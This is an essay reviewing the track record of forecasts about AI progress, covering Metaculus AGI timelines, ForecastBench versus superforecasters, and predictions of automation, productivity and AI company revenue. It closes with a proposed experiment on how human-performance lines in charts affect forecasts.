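Even careful forecasting organisations have trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the report that launched its expert panel, because readers found an error in how it had framed a question about future AI progress.

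### Dates that moved both ways

Forecast dates for human-level AI have generally moved closer, though not steadily. On Metaculus, the harder of two popular questions requires a system that can answer expert questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on such questions have fallen from 50 years away to five years away as of 2025, even when robotics is included. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the harder question, so its date seems to have moved about two years later.

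Metaculus users have a longer record on smaller questions. They beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, but their advantage on 56 questions about AI was only about 70% as large as on Metaculus questions in general. Their errors haven't always been in the same direction. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, mentioned by Open Philanthropy, found weak, inconclusive signs that users expected progress too soon.

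*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own research and improves very rapidly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier once more. Revising a date in response to evidence is sensible, but it makes the record harder to judge, because the same forecaster can look too bold or too cautious depending on which date one picks.

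### A forecast that used a human line

Charts that show human performance as a line make it easy to forecast human-level AI by extending the trend in AI scores to that line. The Forecasting Research Institute made one forecast this way. Its ForecastBench measures how well language models predict events, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would close the 0.020 gap in about 15 months. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

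In July 2026 it announced that AI had matched superforecasters. The line had predicted this result well, but whether AI had in fact matched them depends on what the score measures. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that on some questions ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price from a prediction market, which reflects the judgement of its traders. None of the forecasters tested had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. A program that copied the price could therefore have done about as well as the best of them without any skill at forecasting.

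On Metaculus, which compares AI with people differently, professional forecasters remained ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI in May 2026 as close to the website's crowd but still far from its professionals. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of ten professionals beat the leading AI systems on 99 questions. Whether the same projection looks right or too early therefore depends on which human baseline is used.

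### Effects on work

Predictions about jobs have fared differently from predictions about benchmark scores. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other researchers judged by hand whether machines could do the work of 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended those judgements to 702. American employment was higher in 2023 than in 2013.

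Nobody can properly score Frey and Osborne's forecast, because they estimated which jobs technology could do, not how many would disappear, and gave no firm date. As Erdil argues, they were too cautious about technology's abilities, but people who read their 47% figure as a prediction of lost jobs expected the effects far too soon.

Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, by about 0.7% over ten years. That period ends in 2034. The gain is less than 0.1% a year, too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in productivity. Economists would therefore find it much harder to confirm the estimate than to refute it, which they might be able to do within a few years if AI raised productivity ten times as fast.

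Other effects of AI have come sooner than expected. The revenue of the three AI companies in the 2025 survey was almost twice the median forecast, even though the forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. The forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated revenue figure. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still well below the actual $30.4 billion.

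Revenue shows that customers pay for AI but doesn't measure how much work it does for them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that models generally become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it later. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, except on revenue.

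The falling share of inexperienced workers among new hires at technology companies could be another early effect of AI. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 leading technology companies in 2023, but 7% by late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Its panellists disagree about whether AI or the wider economy is responsible.

### Whether seeing a human line changes forecasts

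Few forecasters explain their reasoning well enough to show whether a comparison with human performance misled them. In the 2025 survey, only 33 of the 421 participants gave reasons for their revenue forecast, and most of those reasons were vague. For example, some participants said they had extended past trends but didn't say which ones.

The long-range forecasts that matter most also remain unresolved, and accuracy on short-range questions is a poor guide to which of them will prove right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

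One participant in Steinhardt's contest suspected that seeing the current scores, which Hypermind showed to forecasters, made less informed people guess too low. The remark is the closest thing to evidence on how a chart affects forecasts, but it is untested because nobody in the contest made the same forecasts without seeing the scores.

A similar experiment could test how a line marking human performance on a benchmark chart affects forecasts. Researchers would show all forecasters the same machine scores but randomly assign them a chart with no human line, a line at an average person's score, or a line at an expert's. Everyone would predict next year's score and the date when AI could do a named job. If the line changed the predicted dates but not the predicted scores, it would be affecting what people infer from progress rather than how much progress they expect. None of the contests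 and surveys described here made that comparison.
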